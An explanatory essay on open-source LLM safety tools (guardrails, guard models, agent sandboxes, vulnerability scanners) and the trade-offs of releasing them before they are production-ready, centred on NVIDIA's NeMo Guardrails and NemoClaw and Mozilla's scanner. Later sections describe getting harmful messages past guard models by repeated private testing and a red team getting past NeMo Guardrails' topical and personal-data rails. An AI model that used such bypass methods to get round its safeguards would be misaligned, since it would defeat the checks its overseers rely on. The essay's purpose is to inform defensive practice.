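# Releasing open-source LLM safety tools before they are ready for production

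## What is LLM safety tooling, and what does "not production-ready" mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. Companies build LLMs into customer-service chatbots, search tools and, more recently, agents, which are programs that let a model do things such as open files, call other software and visit websites. LLM safety tooling is software that filters, confines or tests a model or an agent built on one. Its makers include NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, a British government institute and several start-ups. They publish much of it as open source, so anyone can read the code, change it and build it into a product.

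Many of these makers attach a warning. NVIDIA (2026) labels NemoClaw, a package for confining AI agents published in March 2026, "Alpha software" and says it "is not production-ready". Production means use in a live service that customers or a business depend on. The maintainer, the person or organisation that publishes and updates the tool, issues the warning. The integrator, the organisation that builds the tool into its own product or service, has to decide how to respond to it based on what the tool does.

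### One request through a guarded chatbot

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot about a refund and includes her card number in the message. Without safety tooling, the airline's application would pass her message straight to the model and the model's reply straight back to her. A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block, change or flag it. Developers usually place several between the user and the model.

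Her message first goes through the input guardrails. One might mask the card number before the model receives it. Another might send the text to a guard model, which is trained to classify prompts or responses as allowed or not. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was an early open example. In *Purple Llama*, Willison described it as a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B adapted to detect toxic content in a model's input or output. He also noted that the release did little about prompt injection, in which text from an outsider contains instructions that the model follows, and he suspected that Meta's researchers did not yet know how to fix it.

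More recent guard models do address prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, the four models of that name have 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and take 45 to 57 milliseconds per check in their faster mode, which is short enough to run while a customer waits. In the slower mode, they write an analysis before the verdict, for compliance staff to read.

If the message passes, the application can call the chatbot's own model. An airline would probably want answers based on its refund policy, so the application first fetches the relevant passages, any of which a guardrail can reject, and adds them to the question. If the model needs to look up the booking, another guardrail can check what goes to the booking system and what comes back. Output guardrails then check the draft reply and can withhold it or remove personal data. Finally, the application logs which guardrails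 ran, which models it called and how long each step took. Without that log, staff would struggle to find out why a customer with an ordinary question got a refusal.

A programmable guardrail toolkit, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (2023), lets a developer set up this whole sequence in one place. The NeMo Guardrails README, the introductory page of its code repository, lists five types of "rails": input, retrieval, execution and output rails, which correspond to the checks on the refund question, and dialog rails, which steer the conversation. According to NVIDIA's post introducing the toolkit, the software converts the user's message into a canonical form (a short standard phrase for what the user wants), finds or generates a matching rule, plans the next action and generates the reply. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* contrasts rails, which sit outside the model and work while the application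 runs, with safety that a developer trains into the model. The toolkit mostly provides places to add checks. With no rails configured, it forwards each request to the model, so installing it alone adds no protection.

Output validators are narrower, each testing whether a piece of text meets a stated condition. Guardrails AI, a company whose open-source framework has the same name, distributes validators as separate packages. Dozens are listed on PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which most Python programmers install code. One checks that a database query is syntactically correct, another checks that text is exactly two words long, and a third detects jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. The packages look alike in the list, but unlike the two-word check, which is correct by definition, the jailbreak detector produces estimates and has an error rate.

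An agent sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an AI agent can access, whereas guardrails work on text. NemoClaw builds a sandbox around OpenClaw, an always-on assistant. NVIDIA's *Overview* (2026) lists three Linux features that enforce the limits: Landlock, which restricts access to files; seccomp, which restricts the requests a program may make of the operating system; and network namespaces, which give a program a separate view of the network. The agent starts with no access. When it tries to contact an unknown host, the sandbox blocks the connection and asks the human operator for approval. If the airline's chatbot could pay out refunds by itself, a sandbox would limit which payment systems it could contact, no matter how persuasive the customer's message was.

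Test tools run before launch and between releases. A vulnerability scanner such as garak sends a model large batches of hostile prompts and counts the failures. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, each "probe" comes with detectors that judge the replies. The software collects ten replies per prompt by default, reports a failure rate for each probe, and logs successful attacks separately. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT that February for red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a more general framework for evaluating language models, with ready-made parts for prompting, tool use and grading. If one of these programs crashes, the airline loses a test run, but its customers don't notice.

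The categories overlap in practice. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) is a guardrail system for agents, and developers can add scanners to it by writing a search pattern or a prompt. According to its PyPI page, it comes with PromptGuard 2, a guard model for prompt injection; a module that audits an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it from its task; and CodeShield, which checks model-written code for security problems.

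### Error rates, flaws and vulnerabilities

A guardrail that makes guesses can miss harmful inputs and flag harmless ones. Its recall is the share of harmful inputs it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose the airline receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and its guardrail has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The guardrail catches 95 harmful messages and misses 5. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so about two thirds of the messages it flags are harmless.

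Developers often fold both kinds of error into one figure, the F1 score:

\[
F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}
\]

Here \(TP\) is the number of harmful inputs caught, \(FP\) the number of harmless inputs flagged and \(FN\) the number of harmful inputs missed. The guardrail's F1 score on the airline's traffic is 190/393, or 48%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it scores 96% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. SingGuard-NSFA's developers report F1 scores above 94% on three multilingual test sets, according to Help Net Security. An integrator cannot use those scores to estimate how many customers the tool would wrongly block without knowing the mix of harmful and harmless inputs in the test sets and in its own service.

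A guardrail can also break, for example because the guard model behind it does not respond. It fails open if it then lets traffic through unchecked, and fails closed if it blocks it.

In security, the broadest term is "flaw", which means any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a safety or security policy. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit to break the software's security. A bypass gets disallowed content past a guardrail without exploiting a coding error. Calling garak a "vulnerability scanner" is loose by these definitions, because much of what it looks for is undesirable model behaviour that involves no coding error.

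Guardrails AI has had a vulnerability in the strict sense. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10 of the framework that let a malicious file run an attacker's code on the computer of whoever loaded it. The flaw was unrelated to how accurately the validators judged text. The entry gives it a score of 8.8 under version 3.1 of CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, and 8.6 under version 4.0. Both scores are in the "high" band.

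A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets maintainers, customers and security teams refer to the same problem. Debian's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) page, for example, records the malicious version of the Guardrails AI package that an attacker uploaded to PyPI on 11 May 2026. This was a supply-chain attack, which targets users through the packages or build systems they trust.

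### Alpha, beta, preview and general availability

No authority awards release labels. Maintainers choose their own, and custom gives the words a rough meaning.

A maintainer who labels a tool "alpha" is usually still working out the design. Interfaces, meaning the commands, functions and file formats through which other software uses the tool, can change without notice, and users are not entitled to support. NVIDIA's terms for NemoClaw are typical. NVIDIA warns of breaking changes between releases and says it is publishing the tool to gather feedback and enable early experiments. "Beta" normally means that the main features exist and the maintainer wants more people to try them. Interfaces still change, but less often than in an alpha, and developers tend to provide support only when they have time. "Preview" is a vendor's word for early access on limited terms. It describes the offer more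 than the state of the code, and NVIDIA applies both "alpha" and "early preview" to NemoClaw.

A "general availability" release is one that the maintainer offers for production use. Users can expect stable interfaces and, where they pay for the product, a support contract and security fixes for a stated period. NVIDIA makes this distinction in its guardrail software without using the term. Its *Overview* of the NeMo Guardrails library describes the library as a package for building and testing guardrails. It describes a separate microservice, which wraps the library in a container image for deployment on servers, as "production-ready". NVIDIA's product page lists enterprise-grade support among the product's benefits. The library and the microservice read the same configuration files, so the airline could move its rules from one to the other unchanged, but it would get a different set of commitments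 from NVIDIA.

A label such as "alpha" is a poor guide to how a project handles security fixes. NVIDIA asks people to report vulnerabilities in NemoClaw privately even though it is an alpha, and Microsoft makes a similar request on the page for its *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, which is past version 1.0. Accepting private reports does not commit a maintainer to a fix by any particular date. With an alpha, the fix may also arrive in a release that breaks the user's configuration.

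Version numbers are a second signal. Many projects follow semantic versioning, a convention that the programmer Tom Preston-Werner wrote down, in which a version has three numbers. From 1.0.0 onwards, the maintainer raises the first number when a change breaks existing uses, the second for new features that break nothing, and the third for fixes. Below 1.0.0, anything may change at any time.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails list several changes that can break existing code. NVIDIA removed a parameter, so code that still passes it now stops with an error. It also changed what two functions return when called with certain options, renamed actions that some custom rules call, and stopped accepting configurations sent with requests to one of the server's endpoints. Any one of these changes would have required a new first number in a project past 1.0 that followed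 the convention.

The same release also changed how IORails, one of the toolkit's two engines, handles checks that break. Output rails on streamed replies now fail closed if an action fails, and an unreadable answer from a content-safety model no longer counts as a pass. Integrators who delay the upgrade to avoid rewriting code also go without these fixes.

### Widely used below 1.0

Inspect has never reached version 1.0. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) package page classifies it as beta, and its version number has started with 0.3 since April 2024, through more than 200 releases. Yet pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page, which counts downloads from PyPI, shows 115.5 million, including 3.7 million within 30 days. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* page shows 5.3 million for NeMo Guardrails, including 479,164 in 30 days. Both counts overstate the number of users because they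 include automated traffic, such as build servers that download the package again for every test run. They don't measure how many production services depend on either tool, but they do show that a version number below 1.0 deters few people.

Two more tools in this group are NVIDIA's *garak* and Guardrails AI. The garak scanner was at version 0.15.0 in June 2026, and its team writes on the project's website that many companies have built successful products on it. The Guardrails AI framework reached 0.10.2 that month, the latest of 105 versions in Snyk's *guardrails-ai* listing.

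NeMo Guardrails dropped its beta label without reaching version 1.0. Ecosyste.ms' *NeMo Guardrails* copy of the README calls version 0.12.0 a beta, and at version 0.17.0 NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* README still recommended against production use. By version 0.21.0, in May 2026, the README no longer included the label or the advice. LlamaFirewall, by contrast, went from version 0.0.0 to version 1.0.0 in six days, from 23 to 29 April 2025, according to piwheels' *llamafirewall* page.

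| Tool | Kind | First release | Label or version then | Label and version now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Guardrail toolkit | 2023 | Beta (at 0.12.0) | No beta label; 0.25.0 (November 2026) | Ecosyste.ms, NVIDIA, pepy.tech |
| garak | Vulnerability scanner | 2023 | Below 1.0 | 0.15.0 (June 2026) | NVIDIA |
| PyRIT | Red-teaming framework | February 2024 | 0.1.0 | 1.1.0 (October 2026) | Microsoft, Microsoft |
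| Inspect | Evaluation framework | April 2024 | 0.0.1 | Beta; 0.3.271 (September 2026) | UK AI Security Institute |
| LlamaFirewall | Guardrails for agents | April 2025 | 0.0.0 | 1.0.3 (May 2025); one component "production-ready" | piwheels, PyPI |
| NemoClaw | Agent sandbox | March 2026 | Alpha, early preview | Alpha; 0.0.9 (spring 2026) | NVIDIA, NVIDIA |

Six days from first upload to 1.0.0 is quick, though Meta may well have used the software internally for much longer. The version number reflects a decision about interfaces, and neither it nor any of the labels measures recall or false positives. A maintainer can also claim readiness without any history to support the claim. In January 2026 PyPI (2026) listed version 0.1.0 of a package named afterdark-llm-firewall, which its publisher described as a "Production-ready security layer for AI applications". PyPI does not check such descriptions.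 It tells users in a standing note that it distributes packages without auditing them and cannot guarantee their quality, security or suitability.

NVIDIA has dropped the beta label from the README, but writes there that the built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable for a given production use ..." and calls evaluating the safety of an LLM application an open research question. The caveat would make equal sense at version 1.0 or 5.0. If a generally available database loses one record in twenty, it has a bug that the vendor will fix, but a generally available guardrail that misses one harmful message in twenty may be working as its developers expected.

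Vendors that make performance claims publish them separately from the label. NVIDIA reports on its product page that running up to five guardrails in parallel improved compliance with a set of policies by a factor of 1.5 (1.4 elsewhere on the page) and added about half a second per response. NVIDIA measured this on its own benchmark, so the airline would still have to measure recall and false positives on its own traffic.

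### What the licence allows

NVIDIA distributes NeMo Guardrails, NemoClaw and garak under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the UK AI Security Institute distributes Inspect under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use the software for any purpose, including commercial ones, and both provide it "as is", without a warranty. NVIDIA's notice for NemoClaw adds that people use the software at their own risk. How far these disclaimers protect a maintainer in court depends on the applicable law. Neither licence makes permission depend on the code's maturity, so NVIDIA's warning "Do not use this software in production environments" is advice, and a company that ignores it does not breach the licence.

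By contrast, the provider of a hosted service sets terms of use and can cut off customers who ignore them. NVIDIA Build, the company's hosted service for trying out models, is only for evaluation and testing, and NVIDIA prohibits its use in production. NemoClaw's standard setup sends the agent's requests to a model on that service. An integrator could therefore use NemoClaw's code to serve paying customers without breaching the licence, but would first have to connect it to a different model provider.

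## Why publish safety software before it is finished?

A maintainer could avoid these warnings by keeping the code private until it was finished. Maintainers who publish early mostly want things a private project cannot get, such as bug reports from strangers, trials on unfamiliar computers and use in other companies' products.

### What developers hope to gain

In NemoClaw's README, NVIDIA asks for feedback and invites users to file issues, which are public reports of bugs and missing features. It asked for similar help with NeMo Guardrails in 2023. Some companies also contribute work to OpenShell, a second NVIDIA project that NemoClaw installs to enforce the sandbox's limits. Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, said that many enterprises had "contributed back" to OpenShell and mentioned SAP and ServiceNow, according to TweakTown. She also said that agents have to fit into each company's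 security policies, which a supplier can't easily see from outside.

Trials on other people's machines matter more for a sandbox than for most programs, because its protection depends on the computer it runs on. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Enterprise Readiness and Admin Capability Guidance*, NemoClaw's file restrictions work fully only on version 5.13 or later of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On older kernels, NemoClaw falls back on the ordinary separation that containers provide. NVIDIA also lists known problems with running several sandboxes at once, including two trying to use the same network port. NVIDIA can test the common combinations of hardware, operating system and agent, but its customers will always have others.

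Outside scrutiny is a separate benefit, since people can read the code without running it. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, which announces a scanner from Mozilla's AI security team, argues that the internet benefits when anyone can audit the software that is running. Companies have good reason to want a sandbox to be open to audit, because they trust it with passwords and private files. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it, though people have since found vulnerabilities in both NemoClaw and OpenShell.

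Developers also argue that users can't wait. In its launch post for OpenShell, NVIDIA compares the software that runs today's agents to the early web, which was powerful but lacked basic protections. It says that an agent's owner wants safety, capability and autonomy, but existing approaches reliably provide only two at a time. A safe and autonomous agent lacks the access it needs to finish the job. A safe and capable agent keeps stopping to ask for approval. A capable and autonomous agent has guardrails that run inside the same process they are supposed to restrain. OpenShell is designed to enforce the limits outside that process, so that even an agent under an attacker's control cannot override them. Mozilla argues that many companies already have AI in production without knowing where it is vulnerable. If that is right, spending a year finishing a tool in private leaves those companies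 without it for that year. The argument supports releasing some sandbox or scanner soon, but it doesn't show that any particular one works.

The last reason is influence, which developers are less direct about. NVIDIA writes in the same launch post that infrastructure decisions made "in the next six to 12 months" will shape how enterprises deploy agents for a long time. It doesn't say that it published early to set the standard, but a company that believes this has an obvious reason not to wait for version 1.0. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, writes in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* that if enterprises adopt OpenShell as their standard, NVIDIA will control the layer that governs agents even when they run on competitors' models.

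NVIDIA also has hardware to sell. Its marketing page *NemoClaw* (2026) includes an estimate that autonomous agents could raise demand for running models a thousandfold. In October 2026 the company announced a design that combines the free OpenShell software with its own processors and network chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said agents could "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", naming three NVIDIA product lines (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*).

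### What NVIDIA told developers and what it told buyers

NVIDIA announced NemoClaw and OpenShell on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference. In the press release, NVIDIA (2026) said that the software would make autonomous agents "more trustworthy, scalable and accessible to the world" and that it supplied a missing layer of infrastructure. The release does not contain the words "alpha" or "preview". The closest thing to a warning is NVIDIA's statement, in the legal text at the end, that many of the products described "remain in various stages".

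The gap is widest for OpenShell. In the README, NVIDIA calls it "proof-of-life: one developer, one environment, one gateway" and tells users to expect rough edges. A copy that Ecosyste.ms held in June 2026 has the same alpha warning. But in the launch post, NVIDIA says OpenShell is designed to scale from a single developer to enterprise-wide deployments. Both statements can be true, since a design can allow for growth that the code does not yet support, but a buyer who read only the post would not have learned that enterprise support was still to come.

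Later publicity widened the gap. On its marketing page, dated 10 June, NVIDIA called NemoClaw "an enterprise-grade distribution of OpenClaw", less than two weeks after it had stated in the README that the software was not production-ready. Much of the page is a list of questions about the best or safest way to run an agent, and the answers recommend NemoClaw. NVIDIA's *Explore and Build Claws* offers a course to people who want to take what they have built with the tools "to production". The product page, where NVIDIA promised in November to move teams "from prototype to governed deployment", had no alpha label either. It did have the one-line installation command, so visitors could install NemoClaw without opening the README.

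Some of NVIDIA's other pages do include a warning. *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* (2026), a page in NVIDIA's online catalogue, states that both tools are in early preview, and NVIDIA says the same in a blog post on OpenShell. The plainest warning is in an installation guide for NVIDIA's desktop AI computers: "This is a demo, not a production-ready solution." There, NVIDIA tells users to install the software only on a fresh device or virtual machine with no personal data or sensitive credentials, and makes them solely responsible for whatever they connect.

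A buyer would therefore have received different messages from the repository and the publicity. NVIDIA usually said that agents would run "more safely", which is a comparison with running OpenClaw unprotected and is compatible with alpha software. Press coverage did not always keep the comparison. TechRadar's *This is as big of a deal as HTML* (2026) did, reporting that NemoClaw "looks to make OpenClaw safer". Zuhair (2026) dropped it, writing in the headline of *NVIDIA Launches NemoClaw to Fix What OpenClaw Broke* that enterprises now had "a Safe Way to Deploy AI Agents".

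By November NVIDIA had also written its guidance on enterprise readiness, for its field staff and for companies evaluating NemoClaw. In it, NVIDIA gives every feature a status and says that NemoClaw is not "a hardened, multi-tenant enterprise control plane", meaning a secure central system from which a company could manage agents for many separate groups of users.

| What a large company may expect | NVIDIA's status | In practice |
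|---|---|---|
| Blocking of unapproved connections | Supported | One-off approvals lapse if the operator deletes and recreates the sandbox |
| One console for many machines | Manual | Staff manage each machine separately |
| Central audit records | Manual | Staff export logs by hand |
| Company single sign-on | Roadmap only | Agents rely on device pairing or access tokens |
| Different permissions for different operators | Out of scope | NemoClaw assumes one trusted operator per machine |
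| Separation of users who do not trust each other | Out of scope | NemoClaw separates sandboxes, but not users on one machine |
| Spending limits | Model provider's job | NemoClaw does not cap spending |

The software can already perform its basic function, which is to block connections that nobody has approved. Most of the missing features are those the software industry calls "enterprise-grade". NVIDIA tells its staff to say that these features are missing and not to promise dates for fixes. This is good advice, but NVIDIA's marketing page did not follow it. The guidance is also slightly inconsistent, because it recommends NemoClaw's standard setup "for production workflows".

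Well-known companies started using the software anyway. In June NVIDIA (2026) named Cadence, Dassault Systèmes, Siemens and Synopsys, which make engineering software, among the first to build agents with NemoClaw. In December it announced that CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and others had adopted OpenShell. NVIDIA was using big customers to promote software that it had released as a one-developer alpha. It is unclear from these lists how many companies ignored the warning, because "adopted" can mean anything from a trial by a few engineers to a service that customers depend on.

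### What Mozilla published and what it kept

0DIN, the team behind Mozilla's scanner, released the code on 23 March 2026, a week after NemoClaw, without an alpha warning. 0DIN calls the tool "enterprise-ready" on its product page, *Open-Source AI Security Scanner*. The scanner runs NVIDIA's garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports. 0DIN published the whole program but withheld most of its own attacks.

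Mozilla listed 179 community probes in 35 families, plus six probes from its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for new ways to manipulate AI systems. In the scanner's documentation, 0DIN attributes the 179 to garak's community library, but a reader could easily take them for Mozilla's own findings because Mozilla also wrote that it was seeding the scanner from the bounty programme. The programme supplied 6 of the 185 free probes, about 3%. Customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 "pre-disclosure" probes, which test for techniques that are not yet public. On launch day 0DIN was keeping roughly 80 bounty probes for each one it gave away, although it promised to release 19 more findings the next day.

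0DIN is open about the business reasons. In its launch post, 0DIN calls the free scanner "the delivery mechanism" for the attack information it collects, and says it chose the Apache 2.0 licence because it wants the scanner in as many environments as possible. It planned to offer trials of its paid service two days later. 0DIN also sells full access to a feed of attacks it has already disclosed, with a free tier for casual readers. Antivirus companies have long done something similar, giving away a basic program and charging for more. On the product page 0DIN promises "no paywalled features", which is accurate about the program, but the scanner's usefulness depends on how current its attacks are. Subscriptions are one way to pay the researchers who find them.

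Safety is also a reason to hold probes back. A probe is a working attack, so publishing it before the model's developer has responded would help attackers first. Mozilla says it will add probes to the free library as it discloses the underlying findings. During the delay, subscribers can test their own systems against attacks that few outsiders know about. But any subscriber could leak an attack, and companies that cannot pay remain exposed without knowing it. 0DIN also has a financial reason to prolong the delay, because a probe is worth more to subscribers while it is secret. It says only that it will release exclusive probes "periodically". A fixed maximum delay would remove much of this conflict of interest.

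### Previews from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each released safety tooling as a "research preview" in October 2025, but both releases differ considerably from NemoClaw. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic developed it for Claude Code, its own coding agent, and published it to help other developers build more secure agents. Anthropic warns in the README that interfaces and configuration formats may change. Since its own customers use the same technology, the company would have to fix serious bugs even if no outsider used the preview. NVIDIA built NemoClaw around an agent that someone else had created, so it had to rely more on outside users for early experience with the software.

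OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of guard models that anyone can download and run. The integrator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks it. OpenAI asked researchers and safety specialists for feedback and published two weaknesses with the release. Conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. Those two facts are more useful to an integrator than the word "preview". A slow check might be acceptable for a forum that reviews a few hundred posts a day, but probably not for the airline's chatbot, where a customer is waiting.

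### False assurance

Critics of early release worry that people who install an unfinished safety tool will feel protected and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Supporters usually reply that people were already running agents with no sandbox, so an imperfect one must be an improvement, but that follows only if people remain as careful with the sandbox as they were without it.

Suppose an unprotected agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident, and its owner has connected it to accounts worth $10,000. If an incident would cost her the full amount, her expected loss is $200 a year. If a sandbox cuts the chance to 1% but makes her feel safe enough to connect accounts worth $50,000, her expected loss rises to $500 a year, even though the sandbox works as intended. She may also get more use from the agent.

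NVIDIA offered the software partly as a way to give agents more access, saying in its press release that they would get "the access they need to be productive" while the software enforced limits on them. Following the installation guide's advice to use a clean machine would keep the possible loss small. But an assistant that cannot see its owner's email or files is much less useful, so many users will be tempted to give it that access anyway.

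The objection seems sound as a criticism of how companies promote alpha software, but weaker as an argument against publishing it. Developers who read the repository knew the software was unfinished. People who learned about NemoClaw from the product page or the press were the most likely to be misled, and NVIDIA could have warned many of them with one sentence next to the installation command.

### Can attackers study an open filter?

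Publishing a guardrail also gives attackers a copy. Advocates of open security software usually answer with Kerckhoffs's principle. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret, because the enemy will eventually learn it. Only the key, which users can easily change, should need to stay secret. Modern cryptographers accept this and publish their algorithms so that others can look for mistakes.

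The principle works because an attacker who knows the algorithm still has to find the key, which is almost all of the work. A 128-bit key has \(2^{128}\), or about \(3.4 \times 10^{38}\), possible values. An attacker who tried a billion a second would need around \(5 \times 10^{21}\) years on average to find the key. With a sound cipher, a nearly correct key gives no sign of being close. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it, and the published algorithm is as secure as before.

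A guard model has no equivalent of the key. Its judgements come from its weights, the numbers that it learned in training, and these are what the developer publishes. The attacker doesn't need to recover a secret, only to find a harmful message that the model wrongly allows, and unless recall is 100% such messages exist. If recall is \(r\) and each attempt had an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of \(n\) attempts gets through would be

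\[
P = 1 - r^n
\]

If a safety model has a recall of 95%, an attacker making independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful message past it within 20 attempts, and a 95% chance within 60. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns from each failure may need fewer. The operator of a live service can see the failures in the logs and suspend the account, but an attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can test messages in private and send only the one that worked. The same message may then work against other services that use the model, and fixing this requires retraining the model and persuading every integrator to upgrade.

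Secrecy is not a strong defence either. Mozilla says that the techniques behind its six bounty probes had all worked against AI systems in production. Openness also lets defenders measure a model's recall on their own traffic without sending customers' messages to a supplier. An integrator can still keep part of an open system private, such as the score at which it blocks a message or, with gpt-oss-safeguard, the wording of its policy. The integrator can change these settings easily, but an attacker can learn a good deal about them by watching what the service blocks.

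Kerckhoffs's principle fits a sandbox much better than a guard model. If the operator's rules forbid a connection, the sandbox should block it no matter how well the attacker knows the code. The attacker can get out only through a bug in the software or a mistake in the rules. Outside readers can help find bugs, and once the maintainer fixes one, it usually stays fixed. The security case for publishing OpenShell's code is therefore stronger than the case for publishing a guard model's weights, because each reader may find new errors in the model and no single repair removes them all.

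### Abandoned tools

A developer can publish a tool in an afternoon but then be responsible for maintaining it for years. Safety tools become less effective even if their code stays the same, because attackers find new methods. 0DIN uses this as a selling point, promising "an actively maintained probe library, not a static checklist". When a maintainer loses interest or funding, the last version normally stays on PyPI, build servers keep downloading it, and integrators may not notice that the updates have stopped.

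Supporters of open source reply that anyone can take over an abandoned project, whereas the customers of a failed closed product may be left with nothing. The licences do allow a takeover, and 0DIN has already built a substantial product on NVIDIA's garak. But continuing a project also requires engineers with time to work on it. If NVIDIA stopped work on garak, 0DIN would have to maintain the core of its scanner itself or replace it, and smaller users would have to hope that somebody else maintained garak.

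NVIDIA wants agents to run on its hardware and Mozilla wants subscribers, so both have a commercial reason to keep paying engineers. But commercial interests also produced the overstated publicity for NemoClaw, and that reason to keep paying can disappear if a company changes strategy. A hobbyist or a university group may describe a tool more modestly but be unable to fix it two years later.

### Questions to settle before release

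A developer who has decided that early release is worthwhile should be able to answer these questions first, and to publish most of the answers:

- Who should use the tool now, and what should they keep away from it? "A fresh machine with no personal data" is a usable answer. "At your own risk" leaves the user to guess.
- Will people see the warning if they read only the product page or copy only the installation command?
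- What has the developer tested? For a guard model, users need recall and false-positive rates and a description of the test data. For a sandbox, they need the operating systems and versions on which every restriction works.
- What would an attacker gain from the code, the weights or the test prompts? If the developer holds something back, who gets it early, and by what date will everyone else have it?
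- Who will read the feedback? Asking thousands of strangers for bug reports creates work, and a vulnerability report should not have to wait behind feature requests.
- What has to happen before the alpha label comes off? In NemoClaw's documentation, NVIDIA asked for feedback "as the project continues to stabilize", which gives an integrator nothing to check.
- Who will maintain the tool in two years' time, and how will users find out if the answer becomes "nobody"?

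## What happened after NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails?

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023 as an unfinished tool with a disclaimer, and paid support is now available. A company with a rival product tested it within weeks and later advised clients to avoid it. NVIDIA has since replaced or added much of the code. It has also dropped its warning against production use, though not because of any published test result.

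### The launch

NVIDIA released version 0.1.0 on 25 April 2023. According to Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), an outside review, NVIDIA said its sample configurations were meant as examples of how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features". NVIDIA strongly recommended "customization and strengthening" before production use.

Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research, announced the toolkit to businesses in *Right on Track* without repeating that advice. He wrote that the software included all the code, examples and documentation they needed to add safety to applications that generate text, but he also called good guardrails a hard problem that would need a lot more research. His most impressive example of real use was a South Korean mobile operator whose assistant had held 8 million conversations with customers. But the operator had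 used NeMo, NVIDIA's larger framework for building language models, so the example was not evidence that the new guardrails worked. A hurried reader could easily have confused NeMo with NeMo Guardrails.

Press coverage was even more confident. In *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023), SiliconANGLE wrote the same day that developers now had "an easy solution" for setting a chatbot's boundaries. Journalists were not solely to blame for the overstatement, because Cohen had told the outlet that language models are difficult to use if you are afraid of what they might say, and added, "The guardrails system solves that problem." NVIDIA's publicity for NemoClaw three years later was overstated in the same way.

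### Rules and model calls

Developers write the toolkit's conversation rules in Colang, a small language that NVIDIA created. They give each kind of user message, such as a greeting or an insult, a name, called its canonical form, and a few example sentences. They then write flows, which set out what should happen next. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user insults the chatbot and the flow has it calmly say it is willing to help. An airline could write a flow that answers any question about politics with a fixed refusal.

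Even with fixed rules, the toolkit uses a language model to determine which rule applies. When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the example sentences closest to it in meaning and includes them in a prompt for the model to name the message's canonical form. If a flow matches that form, the toolkit follows it. If none does, it can prompt the model to generate the next step. The model also writes the reply unless the developer has written one in advance.

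A single message can therefore need three model calls, each of which can go wrong. As an invented example, if each call gave the intended result 98% of the time and errors were independent, all three would succeed for about 94% of messages, and all thirty calls in a conversation of ten such messages would succeed only about 55% of the time. This is why a chatbot can break a rule even when the developer has written it clearly.

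Other rails prompt a model directly. A fact-checking rail, for example, has a model check whether the source material supports a draft reply. In 2023 NVIDIA's sample configurations used text-davinci-003, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as did the chatbot that Robust Intelligence tested. In the abstract of its paper on the toolkit, NVIDIA describes the rails as "independent of the underlying LLM". That is true in the sense that developers can change the model without rewriting their rules, but the rules will work only as well as the new model applies them.

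### What Robust Intelligence tested

Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company, sold a product called AI Firewall, which did much the same job as NeMo Guardrails. The company tested version 0.1.0 of NeMo Guardrails in three ways and wrote up the results in two posts, the first on 31 May 2023.

The first test used one of NVIDIA's sample configurations without changes. The chatbot was supposed to answer questions about the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' jobs report for April 2023 and politely decline everything else. It generally did so when the questions were simple. But the testers got past this topical rail, as they later did with a rail protecting personal data. Once off topic, the chatbot answered only factual questions. For a business, that would be more of an expense and an embarrassment than a danger.

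The reliability problems they found are more interesting. The chatbot could behave "dramatically differently" after each restart. An instruction from earlier in a session resurfaced after the tester had moved on, and once the chatbot made up a question and answered it. By the end of one session, the guardrail was rejecting a legitimate question about the jobs report with a stock "I don't know". At the airline, the same problem would mean that the chatbot refused to answer a customer's ordinary refund question because of something earlier in the chat.

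Robust Intelligence could not tell whether the variation came from the guardrails, the model or both. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a chatbot with no guardrails would vary too. Asking the model the same questions without the guardrails, with the randomness set as low as possible, would have helped to separate the causes. The company also didn't report how many sessions it ran or how many of its attempts failed, so its results show that these problems occurred but can't be used to calculate recall or a false-positive rate.

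In the second test, described in Robust Intelligence's follow-up post, the testers invented a phone company with 50 plans and asked the chatbot to recommend one. When they supplied the plans as a table, none of the details in its answer came from the table. The testers thought the model was probably the cause, since language models at the time handled tables poorly. They rewrote the table as sentences and later added NVIDIA's fact-checking rail.

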